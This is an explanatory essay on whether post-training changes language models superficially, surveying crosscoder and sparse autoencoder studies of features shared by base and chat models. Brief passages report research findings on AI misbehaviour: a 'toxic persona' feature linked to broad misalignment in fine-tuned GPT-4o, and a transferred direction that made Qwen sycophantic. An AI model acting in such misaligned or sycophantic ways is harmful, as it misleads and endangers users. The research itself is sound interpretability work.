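# What shared and chat-specific features say about the superficial alignment hypothesis

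## The hypothesis and the tools used to test it

The superficial alignment hypothesis is that an AI chat assistant gains nearly all of its knowledge and skill during pretraining, when a large language model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous corpus. According to the hypothesis, the further training that turns this model into an assistant mainly teaches it a way of answering.

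Since 2024, researchers have been able to study this question by comparing a model's internal states before and after the second phase. They break these states into many small units called features, each meant to match one concept, and check which features the two versions share. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) reported in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* that most features are shared. This could mean that alignment taught the chat model only a style of responding. How strongly the finding supports this interpretation depends on what the hypothesis claims, which is less clear than one might expect, and on which differences the method can detect.

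### What the hypothesis claims

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gave the superficial alignment hypothesis its name and standard wording. It says that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", while alignment teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". Pretraining text contains forum quarrels, recipes, court filings and patient answers to strangers' questions, and a pretrained model can continue any of these. On this view, the model only has to learn that a user wants the patient answer. Zhou and colleagues reasoned that if alignment is largely a matter of style, a fairly small set of examples should be enough, and they tested this by tuning a model on 1,000 examples.

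The hypothesis makes one claim about where capabilities come from and another about what alignment teaches. Its corollary adds a third, about how much training alignment takes. One of these claims can be true when another is false, though people often treat them as one. For instance, a model might learn something nobody would call a style from a thousand examples, or only style from a million.

The hypothesis also lacks clear definitions. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) object that "knowledge", "capabilities" and "subdistribution of formats" never had precise meanings. Supporters have therefore cited different kinds of evidence (few training examples, few changed parameters, a well-chosen prompt), and critics have attacked their own readings of the hypothesis. The paper proposes measuring a task's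 complexity by the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it. The hypothesis then becomes the claim that many tasks with no short program of their own have one once the program can use the pretrained model's weights. This version is more precise, but it drops half of the original claim, because program length measures how much a developer must add, not whether the addition is a matter of format. A short program could encode a tone of voice or a rule about which requests to refuse.

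Refusal is hard to classify under the hypothesis. Zhou and colleagues included 13 toxic or malicious prompts in their training examples and wrote responses that declined them in part or in full, so they treated refusal as part of alignment. The apologetic phrasing of a refusal is plausibly a format. Deciding which requests to refuse looks more like judgement, although a defender of the hypothesis can answer that the model acquired this judgement in pretraining and later learned only to act on it. Neither the 1,000-example experiment nor the wording of the hypothesis can settle which reading is correct.

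### What post-training has come to include

A base model has had only pretraining. Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining, and a chat model is a base model that has been post-trained for dialogue.

In 2023, post-training had two main parts. In instruction tuning, a developer trains the model on example instructions paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge the model's outputs, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. Zhou and colleagues used "alignment" to refer to both. They contrasted their thousand examples with instruction datasets of several million examples and with feedback gathered over millions of interactions with annotators.

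By 2026 the list is much longer. In *Large Language Model Post-Training*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) include supervised fine-tuning (training on example responses), preference optimisation, reinforcement learning, feedback on intermediate steps, feedback from automatic verifiers, distillation from a teacher model, and pipelines that chain several of these. They describe the design of post-training as a central source of capability differences among leading systems, which is nearly the opposite of what one would expect if post-training taught only format.

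Developers' accounts suggest that the 2023 hypothesis fits the opening stage of a modern post-training pipeline fairly well and the later stages poorly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a short phase of supervised fine-tuning that sets the response and tool-call formats and "seeds reasoning behaviors", followed by large-scale reinforcement learning that develops capabilities in mathematics, software engineering, web search and other long tasks. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) likewise assigns task formatting, instruction following and reasoning style to supervised fine-tuning, and puts distillation and reinforcement learning after it. *K2-Horizon* (2026) goes furthest, calling post-training a process of "eliciting, refining and adding model capabilities".

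But these descriptions are of what the pipelines' builders intended. They can write that a stage "adds" a capability without measuring what it changed. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand tries before reinforcement learning and nine times in ten afterwards, the training could be described as adding the capability or eliciting it. Zhao and colleagues distinguish more carefully between "policy reshaping", which improves behaviour in regions the model already reaches, and "effective support expansion", which makes useful behaviours more reliably reachable. Even this definition of expansion leaves open whether the model already had the behaviour in some faint form.

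The chat models in the two crosscoder studies that matter most here, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemma 2 2B, date from 2024, and results about them may not hold for models that have since had long reinforcement learning on agentic tasks. The line between pretraining and post-training has also blurred. K2-Horizon's developers put a "mid-training" phase, for longer context and tool use, between the two, so anyone comparing a base model with its chat version has to choose which checkpoint counts as the base.

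### Activations, features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from it and adds the result back in. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream and its value for a given token at a given layer an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final activation into a probability for every possible next token.

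Post-training for dialogue changes a model's weights but normally not its architecture, so a researcher can run the same text through the base model and the chat model and compare their activations at the same layer. People can't interpret raw activations, so the researcher has to break them into parts that people can interpret.

Researchers usually assume that a model represents a concept as a direction in the space of its activations, and they call a concept represented this way a feature. For example, there might be a direction for "this text is in French", and the further an activation extends along it, the more strongly the model represents the text as French. A space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, and models seem to represent many more features than that, so some of the directions must overlap, as the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural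 Networks* (2026) explains. This overlap is called superposition, and it makes individual features harder to read from the activations.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated superposition in small artificial networks and showed that it is useful only when features are sparse, meaning that only a few are active at once. For example, three arrows drawn from one point on a flat plane, 120 degrees apart, can represent three features in two dimensions. If one feature is active at strength 1, a measurement along its own arrow gives 1 and a measurement along either of the others gives −0.5. Setting negative values to zero then recovers the features exactly. If two features are active together at strength 1, each reads only 0.5, so the scheme works as long as this seldom happens.

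### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network meant to undo superposition. It learns a dictionary of far more directions than the activation has dimensions, and rebuilds each activation from a handful of them.

The SAE first encodes the activation. It multiplies the activation by a matrix, adds a bias (a fixed learned offset), and applies a function that sets negative values to zero. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) writes this as f = g(W·a + b), where a is the activation and f is a list with one number for every dictionary entry. Researchers call each entry a latent, and its number measures how active the latent is on this token.

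The SAE also has to keep only a few latents active for each input. One way is an L1 penalty, which adds a term to the training loss that grows with the total activation. Another is the BatchTopK rule, which keeps the n × k largest activation values across a batch of n inputs. With k at 100 and a batch of 1,000 inputs, it keeps 100,000 values, which may include 150 for a complicated input and only 60 for a simple one. After training, a fixed threshold determines which values to keep, so the SAE no longer needs a batch.

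Each latent has a decoder vector, which is its direction in activation space. To decode, the SAE multiplies each vector by its latent's activation, then adds the results together with a bias. For example, a reconstruction might be 4 times the vector for French text, plus 1.5 times the vector for questions, plus the bias. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together so that the reconstruction is as close as possible to the real activation.

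Training rewards the SAE for reconstructing activations with few active latents. It doesn't directly reward finding concepts, but the hope is that the sparsest description uses the same parts as the model does. *Llama Scope* (2024) explains that this is reasonable only if representations decompose into independent, interpretable features, with few active at once and more in total than there are dimensions. It cites counterexamples but still treats this picture as a valuable framework. A latent is therefore a learned unit that may or may not match a feature, and the two terms should be kept distinct. Lindsey and colleagues call latents "features", a common habit that makes a count of dictionary entries sound like a count of the model's concepts.

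### Crosscoders

A crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced, learns a single dictionary for both the base model and the chat model. If researchers instead trained a separate SAE on each model, they would have to match the entries in the two dictionaries, which would differ for reasons unrelated to alignment because SAE training is partly random.

The version that Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, use works as follows. The encoder reads both activations for the same token, adds their contributions, and produces one activation value per latent. That value serves both models. The decoder, by contrast, comes in two halves: every latent has one decoder vector for the base model and another for the chat model, and each model has its own decoder bias. Write f₁, f₂ and so on for the activation values, b₁, b₂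 for the base decoder vectors and c₁, c₂ for the chat decoder vectors. Then:

base reconstruction = f₁·b₁ + f₂·b₂ + … + base bias

chat reconstruction = f₁·c₁ + f₂·c₂ + … + chat bias

A latent with activation 3 adds three times its base vector to the base model's reconstruction and three times its chat vector to the chat model's. If its base vector is zero, it contributes only to the chat model's reconstruction, however active it is. This makes the crosscoder useful for comparing models, because the lengths of a latent's two vectors indicate which model's reconstruction relies on it.

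To put a number on this, Minder and colleagues take from Lindsey and colleagues a quantity called the relative norm difference. The norm of a vector is its length, and for each latent:

relative norm difference = 0.5 × (1 + (chat norm − base norm) / larger norm)

The result runs from 0 to 1. Here it is for three invented latents.

| Chat norm | Base norm | Calculation | Result | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
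| 1 | 1 | 0.5 × (1 + 0/1) | 0.5 | shared |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 × (1 + 1/1) | 1 | chat-only |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 × (1 + 0.5/1) | 0.75 | none |

The classes follow the cut-offs of Minder and colleagues, who call a latent base-only from 0 to 0.1, shared from 0.4 to 0.6 and chat-only from 0.9 to 1. The third latent falls into a gap between the classes. These cut-offs are conventions, and they make "near zero" and "similar length" fairly loose terms. A latent counts as chat-only even when its base vector is a fifth as long as its chat vector, since 0.5 × (1 + 0.8) is 0.9, and as shared even when its base vector is a fifth shorter than its chat vector.

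Other papers use other scales. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) divides the base norm by the sum of the two norms. A score of 0.5 still means shared, but a latent found only in the fine-tuned model scores 0 instead of 1. The third latent in the table, which scores 0.75 on the first scale, scores 0.33 on this one. Readers comparing figures across studies need to check which ratio each study uses.

The ratio also compares only the lengths of the two decoder vectors and ignores their directions. Two vectors of equal length score 0.5 whether they are identical or point in opposite directions, so checking whether a shared latent represents the same thing in both models requires a separate comparison of angles. A base vector of zero shows only that this dictionary did not use this latent to reconstruct the base model's activations, and the base model may still represent the concept in another form. Minder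 and colleagues therefore distinguish chat-only latents, which need only have lopsided norms, from chat-specific latents, which have also passed checks that the base model's activations do not contain them.

### Measuring what a dictionary captures

No dictionary reconstructs activations perfectly. The reconstruction error is the vector left after subtracting the reconstruction from the real activation. Counts of shared and chat-only latents cover only the reconstruction. If alignment changed something that ended up in the error, no latent represents it, so the counts do not include it.

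Variance explained is the usual summary of how large the error is. To compute it, one adds up the squared lengths of the errors over many tokens, divides by the total squared distance of the activations from their average, and subtracts the result from 1. A dictionary scores 1 if it reconstructs every activation exactly and 0 if it always outputs the average activation. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) requires crosscoders on base and aligned models to score above 0.75 for both versions with no more than 250 latents active, which allows nearly a quarter of the variance to remain unexplained.

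To test whether the missing part affects behaviour, researchers compare the model's predictions. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution over next tokens is from another. To compute it, one multiplies each token's probability under the first distribution by the logarithm of that probability divided by the token's probability under the second, then adds up the results. The total is 0 if the distributions are identical. Suppose a chat model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.9 and "Sure" 0.1, and an altered version gives each 0.5. The divergence of the altered version from the original is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. The order of the distributions matters, and swapping them gives about 0.37.

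Minder and colleagues create their altered versions by taking the base model's activation, adding the contributions of chosen latents, and substituting the result for the chat model's own activation. They then run the chat model's remaining layers and measure the KL divergence from the chat model's normal predictions. The smaller the divergence, the more of the chat model's behaviour those latents carry. This measure can disagree sharply with variance explained, which treats every direction alike. A direction that accounts for very little of the variance might still determine whether the model says "Sorry" or "Sure", so a dictionary that missed it would score almost as well on variance explained but much worse on KL divergence.

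## What the hypothesis predicts about features

The superficial alignment hypothesis is not stated in terms of features, so anyone who wants to test it by counting features must first work out how many new ones it allows, and of what kind. This depends on which part of the hypothesis they are testing.

### Four claims in one hypothesis

Someone who calls alignment superficial may mean any of four things. The origin claim is that a model's capabilities come almost entirely from pretraining. The content claim is that alignment teaches mainly format and style. The size claim is that alignment changes the model very little, and the removability claim is that the change is easy to undo.

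These don't always occur together. Refusal, for instance, may draw on judgement from pretraining and still be more than a format. The size of a change also doesn't always match how hard it is to remove. Overwriting one memorised phone number changes a model very little, but nobody can reverse it without the number or the old weights. If a developer trains a whole new personality into a model, but only for conversations that open with a password, the change is large, but users can switch it off by leaving the password out.

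Summaries of the hypothesis tend to mix the claims together. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) does this within two sentences. It says the dominant view is that fine-tuning mainly elicits pretrained capabilities, which is about origin. As support it cites the finding that about 1,000 examples are enough, which is about size, and it takes this to suggest that fine-tuning is merely a stylistic steer, which is about content.

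Even the measured size of fine-tuning depends on whether one counts the bits in the weight changes or in the dataset. Some researchers have compressed the weight changes to about one bit per parameter and concluded that fine-tuning adds little information. Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out that for a model with three billion parameters this is still 3 × 10⁹ bits, a hundred times more than the largest fine-tuning dataset in their experiments, which takes up about 3 × 10⁷ bits.

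A count of new features bears most directly on the size claim, though it measures only one kind of size, the growth in the model's stock of concepts. It bears indirectly on the origin claim if new capabilities require new features. It can't test the content claim, because it doesn't distinguish a feature for bullet points from one for organic chemistry. Even a thousand new features would be consistent with that claim if they all concerned format. A count also can't test removability, which requires trying to remove the change.

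### From shared features to superficial alignment

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) use feature reuse as evidence for a general account of post-training. They note that sparse autoencoders trained on a pretrained model typically work well on its post-trained version. This fits their view that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Their account supports something like the origin claim, but a character in their sense has preferences, beliefs and goals, so alignment has to teach far more than format.

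Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) take a similar position in *Feature Drift*. They argue that fine-tuning recombines existing concepts instead of learning new ones, but describe refusal, their main case, as more complex than format selection. Minder and colleagues are more cautious about reuse. They write that earlier studies hypothesised that fine-tuning mainly repurposes existing capabilities, but that conclusive evidence "remains elusive".

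So these authors all stop short of saying that shared features make alignment superficial. To get that far, one needs four premises:

1. The dictionary captures what alignment changed.
2. A new capability needs new features.
3. Both models use a shared feature in the same way.
4. The number of new latents measures the amount of change.

If all of these were true, a small number of chat-only latents would mean few new capabilities and little change overall. Someone would still have to read the latents to find out whether the change was stylistic.

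### Where the premises fail

A dictionary may not capture what alignment changed. If it can keep only a few latents active, it may never learn a latent for a new direction that matters on one token in 100,000, even if that direction determines whether the model complies or refuses.

Minder and colleagues tested how much of the real difference ends up in the reconstruction error by running their KL divergence test with either the dictionary's part of the chat activation or the error part. The error part did slightly better over full responses, but the dictionary's part did much better over the first few tokens. This is a problem for the argument, because the opening of a response sets its tone and often determines whether the model refuses. The dictionary therefore works best where even a superficial change should show up, and it misses more of what comes later.

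The premise that a new capability needs new features is weaker still, because a model can wire old features into a new computation. Imagine a base model with one feature for harmful requests, one for educational settings and one for declining, and no link from the other two to declining. Post-training adds a rule in the model's later layers:

declining = max(0, harm − education)

A request with harm at 3 and education at 0 now activates declining at strength 3. A question from a toxicology course, with harm at 3 and education at 3, doesn't activate it. The model can now weigh education against harm when deciding whether to answer. The same three features still describe its activations, because only a connection between them changed, and a dictionary of activations doesn't record connections.

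A new computation often leaves an intermediate result that is itself a new feature. But Minder and colleagues' crosscoders read only layer 13, in the middle of Gemma 2 2B, so they would miss a result that first appears in a later layer. The rule in the example above leaves no intermediate result, because it writes directly to the old feature for declining.

Something similar may happen in reasoning models. Galichin and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ward and colleagues, who found a direction in base models that induces backtracking, where a model abandons one line of reasoning and tries another. Fine-tuning for reasoning amplifies this direction. Counting directions can't show whether the improved reasoning is a new capability, because that depends on where it came from, and other kinds of evidence conflict. How far post-training only elicits what a model already has is "very poorly understood,"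 according to Marks and colleagues. They cite one study in which language models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in pretraining, and another in which small models seemed to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch.

Two models can also use a shared feature very differently. Marks and colleagues discuss an experiment by Wang and colleagues (2025) on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which found a "toxic persona" feature that fires on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. Features of this kind were more active in versions of the model that had become broadly misaligned after narrow fine-tuning. Strengthening the toxic persona feature made harmful behaviour by the assistant more common, and suppressing it made such behaviour less common. A crosscoder could class this feature as shared and miss the most important change, which is in how the model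 uses it.

A standard crosscoder is poorly suited to detecting when post-training makes an old concept activate in new contexts. It computes a single activation value per latent for both models, which assumes that the concept is equally active in each. It may even assign a chat-only latent to an old concept that has shifted in this way. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish new latents from old ones whose activation patterns have changed.

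To look for changes in use, one can apply a single fixed dictionary to both models separately. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, did this with Gemma 3 1B, fine-tuning separate copies on four tasks and measuring cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. After training on MultiNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the raw activations at layer 22 had a similarity of 0.960 to the originals. The lists of latent activations had a similarity of only 0.557. (A cosine of 0.96 is less close than it sounds: two vectors of equal length at that angle differ by a vector 28% as long as either.)

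Chopra's starting model was already instruction-tuned, so the experiment measures further fine-tuning, not the step from base to chat. The dictionary may also exaggerate the change, because it sets latents below a threshold to zero, so a small shift can turn one off. But Galichin and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared base and chat models. Where the two models' activations diverged, largely different latents from the same dictionary were active.

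The argument also assumes that the number of new latents measures the amount of change, but a new latent may bring no new ability. Chat models receive conversations with special markers, called template tokens, that show where the user's message ends and the reply begins. A latent that only detects these markers would count as chat-only. Minder and colleagues found that 40% of their chat-only latents fire mainly on template tokens. Some of these may do more than detect formatting, though. When the researchers used the chat model's activations at template tokens and the base model's everywhere else, they recovered at least as much chat behaviour as when they added the more chat-specific half of the latents they tested.

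The count also depends on how researchers set up the analysis. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserve a fixed share of a crosscoder's latents for each model, so the researcher chooses the size of the exclusive set in advance. They tried shares of 1%, 3% and 5%. With the smaller shares they still found the most prominent differences but missed some finer ones, and most of the latents they identified as exclusive did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* gives the researcher less choice but fits new cut-offs for every run, so a latent with the same norm ratio may count as aligned-only in one run and not in another.

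Latents also differ in how much they matter. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) presents a theorem on how localised shifts can produce global changes in behaviour. If that is right, fine-tuning could change only a few latents and still affect almost everything the model does.

Many chat-only latents would not refute the hypothesis, since the base model may represent the same concepts in another form. Jiralerspong and Bricken found a latent for alignment with Chinese Communist Party positions in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B but not in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and they don't conclude that Llama lacks information about those positions.

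### How much the finding should change one's mind

An argument with faulty premises can still provide some evidence. How much depends on how likely the finding would be if the hypothesis were false. Suppose someone starts with even odds between a superficial change and a deep one, and thinks mostly shared features are 95% likely if the change is superficial. If they are 80% likely when the change is deep, Bayes' rule gives:

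belief in a superficial change = 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 0.54

The table varies the second likelihood. All of its figures are illustrative, and none comes from an experiment.

| Chance of mostly shared features if the change is superficial | Chance if the change is deep | Belief in a superficial change, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80% | 54% |
| 95% | 30% | 76% |
| 95% | 5% | 95% |

So almost everything depends on whether a deep change would usually produce many new features. There are good reasons to think it wouldn't.

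Minder and colleagues note that post-training starts from the base model's weights and typically uses far less compute than pretraining, and they cite evidence that fine-tuned models stay close to their base models in parameter space. If an existing feature is useful for a new task, adjusting how the model uses it is easier than building a new one. Marks and colleagues compare this to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones for several purposes. A bat's wing differs greatly from a leg, but a list of the bones in each would look much the same.

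Models can share many features even without a common starting point. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a standard crosscoder on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, which different companies trained separately. Almost no latents were strictly exclusive, meaning that their decoder vector was exactly zero in one model. Even among the 500 most Llama-specific latents, the Qwen vector was typically about an eighth as long as the Llama one. Part of this overlap comes from the crosscoder's training, which favours shared latents, but some of it is real. Using a related crosscoder, the researchers translated a sycophancy direction from Llama into Qwen through the shared latents, and it made Qwen sycophantic in a very similar way.

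One possible explanation is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. *SharedSAE* (2026) summarises it as suggesting that models trained on similar data may learn related geometries, and notes that researchers dispute how far this goes. Sparse dictionaries may also make models look more alike. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) compared which items lie close together in different models' spaces, and found that the overlap was typically higher for sparse features than for the embeddings they came from. The increase was especially clear between models with different training objectives and kinds of data.

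If a bias towards reuse would produce mostly shared features whether the change was superficial or deep, it would do so in every chat model tested. Repeating the experiment on more models therefore adds less evidence than independent results would.

### What the finding rules out

The defender's best reply is that features did not have to be mostly shared. Post-training could have replaced the base model's concepts entirely, but it didn't. Marks and colleagues make this point about the Assistant, writing that "this need not have been the case" because a model could have learned the Assistant from scratch, with representations unrelated to those of the characters in its training data.

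This reply is right, and it shows that a "deep" change could mean two things. Post-training might give a model new concepts, or it might teach the model to use its old concepts in new ways. Suppose, again only for illustration, that someone assigns a probability of 50% to a superficial change, 25% to new uses and 25% to new concepts. They think finding mostly shared features is 95% likely under either of the first two and 5% likely under the third. After that finding, their probability rises to about 66% for a superficial change and about 33% for new uses, and falls to about 2% for new concepts.

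The finding almost rules out one kind of deep change, in which post-training replaces a model's concepts. But a superficial change is still twice as likely as new uses of old concepts, just as it was before the finding. Someone who already doubted that post-training replaces concepts therefore learns very little, and refusal, backtracking and the toxic persona all involve new uses of old concepts.

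Even the case against new concepts is weaker than the invented 5% makes it look. Marks and colleagues warn of a streetlight effect: features that a model reuses from pretraining may be easier to interpret than those it learns during post-training, so researchers would find a disproportionate number of reused features. They also expect the view of post-training as elicitation to hold less well as developers scale up post-training, so new concepts, which were rare in the chat models of 2024, could be more common in later ones.

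## How many features are specific to the chat model

Lindsey and colleagues made the first count in October 2024. They trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. When they compared the lengths of each latent's two decoder vectors, the latents fell into three clear groups: those specific to the chat model, those specific to the base model, and those shared by both. Each model-specific group had between four and five thousand latents, at most half a percent of the total.

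Lindsey and colleagues asked readers to treat these results as preliminary. They could not immediately interpret most of the exclusive latents. They also found a few thousand shared latents whose base and chat vectors barely aligned or even pointed in opposing directions. They suspect that the chat model uses these old concepts in new ways, but they did not investigate this in depth. If they are right, the full list of changes would be much longer than the list of chat-only latents, though still only around 1% of the dictionary.

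A later open replication used Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model with downloadable weights. Its crosscoder had 16,384 latents and explained about 77% of the variance in each model's activations, and the same three groups appeared. Minder and colleagues later recounted its latents, then trained two crosscoders on the same pair of models, at layer 13 of 26. Both have 73,728 latents, of which about 100 are active on a typical token. They differ mainly in that one uses an L1 penalty and the other uses the BatchTopK rule.

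| Crosscoder | Latents | Chat-only | Base-only | Shared | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, L1 | 1,000,000 | 4,000–5,000 | 4,000–5,000 | most of the rest | not reported |
| Gemma 2 2B, open replication, L1 | 16,384 | 265 | 98 | 14,652 | 1,369 |
| Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues, L1 | 73,728 | 3,176 | 1,437 | 53,569 | 15,546 |
| Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues, BatchTopK | 73,728 | 134 | 5 | 62,373 | 11,216 |

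In the last two rows, the remainder is the total minus the three classes. Most of these latents presumably fall in the gaps between the cut-offs, but some may be dead, meaning they almost never fire.

Shared latents are the largest group in every row, but the number of chat-only latents varies widely. Of the two crosscoders that Minder and colleagues trained, the L1 crosscoder has 24 times as many chat-only latents as the BatchTopK one. Both used the same models, layer and dictionary size, so most of that difference must come from the method.

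### Why the L1 penalty produces too many chat-only latents

The L1 penalty on each latent is its activation multiplied by the sum of the lengths of its two decoder vectors, one for the base model and one for the chat model. Lindsey and colleagues also considered using the length of the two vectors concatenated, √(base² + chat²), but preferred the sum. They suggest the concatenated length only for work where model-specific latents don't matter.

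The choice between penalizing the sum of the two vectors' lengths and penalizing their joint length has a large effect on weak base vectors. For a latent that fires at strength 1, with a chat vector of length 1 and a base vector of length 0.3, the sum gives a penalty of 1.3, and deleting the base vector lowers it by 0.3. The joint length gives a penalty of about 1.04, and deleting the base vector lowers it by only about 0.04. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, report that the joint version does not produce exclusive latents. The separation into three groups therefore depends heavily on the penalty and doesn't reflect fine-tuning alone.

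Minder and colleagues describe two ways the L1 penalty can make a latent look chat-only when the base model also has its concept. In one, which they call Complete Shrinkage, the concept contributes less to the base model's activations than to the chat model's, and the penalty pushes the base vector to zero.

Suppose a concept really adds a vector of length 1 to the chat model's activation and one of length 0.3 to the base model's, and the penalty has a weight of 0.6. If b is the length of the base decoder vector, the loss on the base side is:

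(0.3 − b)² + 0.6 × b

For the base model, a vector of the correct length, 0.3, gives a perfect reconstruction but incurs a penalty of 0.18. A vector of length zero has a total loss of 0.09, all of it reconstruction error, and no other length gives a lower loss. The same calculation for the chat model gives a vector of length 0.7. The latent therefore has a relative norm difference of 1, which makes it chat-only. With the true lengths, it would have scored 0.85 and belonged to no class. The base model still uses the concept, but that use is now part of the reconstruction error, which the count leaves out.

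The other problem is Latent Decoupling, in which other latents reconstruct the concept for the base model. Suppose both models represent a concept in the same direction, but each uses it in some contexts where the other doesn't. An accurate dictionary would have a shared latent for the common contexts and a separate exclusive latent for each model's other contexts. But an L1 crosscoder can do just as well with only two latents, a chat-only one for all of the chat model's uses and a base-only one for all of the base model's.

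For example, suppose the concept is active at strength 2 in a common context and its vectors have length 1. A shared latent adds 2 × (1 + 1) = 4 to the loss. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent together add 2 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 4 and give the same reconstruction. The loss therefore doesn't favor the shared latent, and the solution with two latents takes up one slot fewer in the dictionary.

BatchTopK should reduce both problems. It doesn't directly penalize the length of a decoder vector, so it doesn't push weak base vectors to zero. It also limits how many latents can be active, which discourages decoupling because a decoupled pair uses two of those places where a shared latent would use one.

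Minder and colleagues searched the L1 crosscoder for decoupled pairs and found 109 pairs of a chat-only and a base-only latent whose vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9. They found no such pairs in a comparable search of the BatchTopK crosscoder. In about 60% of the L1 pairs, the two latents fired mainly in different contexts, and in some they almost never fired together. A chat-only latent from one of those pairs reflects a real difference in where the models use a concept that both of them have.

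### Checking latents against the base model

Minder and colleagues developed a test called Latent Scaling to find out which chat-only latents are genuine. It measures how well a latent's chat vector can explain the base model's real activations, without using the crosscoder's base vector, which may have shrunk.

Let f(x) be the latent's activation on a token x, d its chat decoder vector and h(x) the model's activation. The test finds the multiplier β that makes β × f(x) × d as close as possible to h(x), measured by squared error over many tokens. The best value has a simple formula:

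β = sum of [f(x) × (d · h(x))] / (sum of f(x)² × length of d squared)

Here d · h(x) is the dot product, which for a d of length 1 is how far the activation extends in the latent's direction. The researchers calculate β once with the base model's activations and once with the chat model's, and divide:

ratio = β for the base model / β for the chat model

A ratio near 0 means the concept is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. The division is necessary because superposition makes features overlap, so even a new direction may correlate slightly with something in the base model, which would give a β above zero.

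For example, suppose a latent fires at strength 1 on ten tokens and has a vector of length 1. The chat model's activation extends 2 units in this direction on all ten tokens. The base model's extends 2 units on four of them and 0 on the other six. Then β is 20/10 = 2 for the chat model and 8/10 = 0.8 for the base model, and the ratio is 0.4. But the ratio would also be 0.4 if the base model's activation extended 0.8 units on every token. The test therefore can't distinguish a concept the base model uses less often from one it uses more weakly.

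Minder and colleagues also run the test separately on two parts of the activation. If the chat vector explains the base model's reconstruction error, the latent is affected by Complete Shrinkage. If it explains the base model's reconstruction, other latents already represent the concept, which is Latent Decoupling. They call a chat-only latent chat-specific if its ratio is below 0.2 for the error and below 0.5 for the reconstruction. These thresholds are fairly lenient, since a concept could be almost half as present in the base model's reconstruction as in the chat model's and still pass.

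Most of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents scored poorly on the overall ratio. Minder and colleagues considered a latent wrongly classified as chat-only if its ratio was above 0.6. They repeated the comparison on two Llama chat models and two models with more specialised training.

| Fine-tuned model | L1: exclusive latents | L1: false | BatchTopK: exclusive latents | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
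| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | none |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | none |

The open replication has the same problems, and its chat-only latents overlap with the shared ones to a similar degree. When Minder and colleagues tested its 265 chat-only latents, 17.7% had reconstruction ratios within the range that covers the middle 95% of shared latents. Many also had high error ratios, which suggests Complete Shrinkage. The replication found fewer chat-only latents than Minder and colleagues' own L1 crosscoder, which they think its smaller dictionary and lack of Gemma's template tokens may partly explain.

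The medical and reasoning models have no exclusive latents under BatchTopK, and these zeros are harder to interpret. The medical model is Gemma's chat model trained further on medicine, and its crosscoder was trained on 39 million tokens of medical text. The reasoning model had extended reinforcement learning meant to help it explore new reasoning strategies.

Both comparisons start from models that had already had post-training, so they cover only the last stage. A supporter of the superficial alignment hypothesis could say that these earlier models already had all the concepts they needed. But if the training did improve the models' medical answers or reasoning, the improvement came without any exclusive latents, which would make a low count a poor guide to how much a model has learned.

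### How the count depends on the cut-off

In Gemma, 134 latents have a relative norm difference of at least 0.9, and nearly all of them pass the check. But 134 may be too low as a corrected count, because latents just below 0.9 may also be largely specific to the chat model.

Minder and colleagues therefore compared equal numbers of latents. They took all 3,176 chat-only latents from the L1 crosscoder and the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norm difference, most of which fall short of 0.9. At every threshold they tried, more of the BatchTopK latents passed Latent Scaling. So the crosscoder with far fewer chat-only latents was better at finding chat-specific ones. They also list how many latents each crosscoder has below several values of the ratio:

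| Latent Scaling ratio | L1 | BatchTopK | BatchTopK, share of dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.2 | 13 | 301 | 0.4% |
| below 0.4 | 201 | 979 | 1.3% |
| below 0.6 | 982 | 2,035 | 2.8% |

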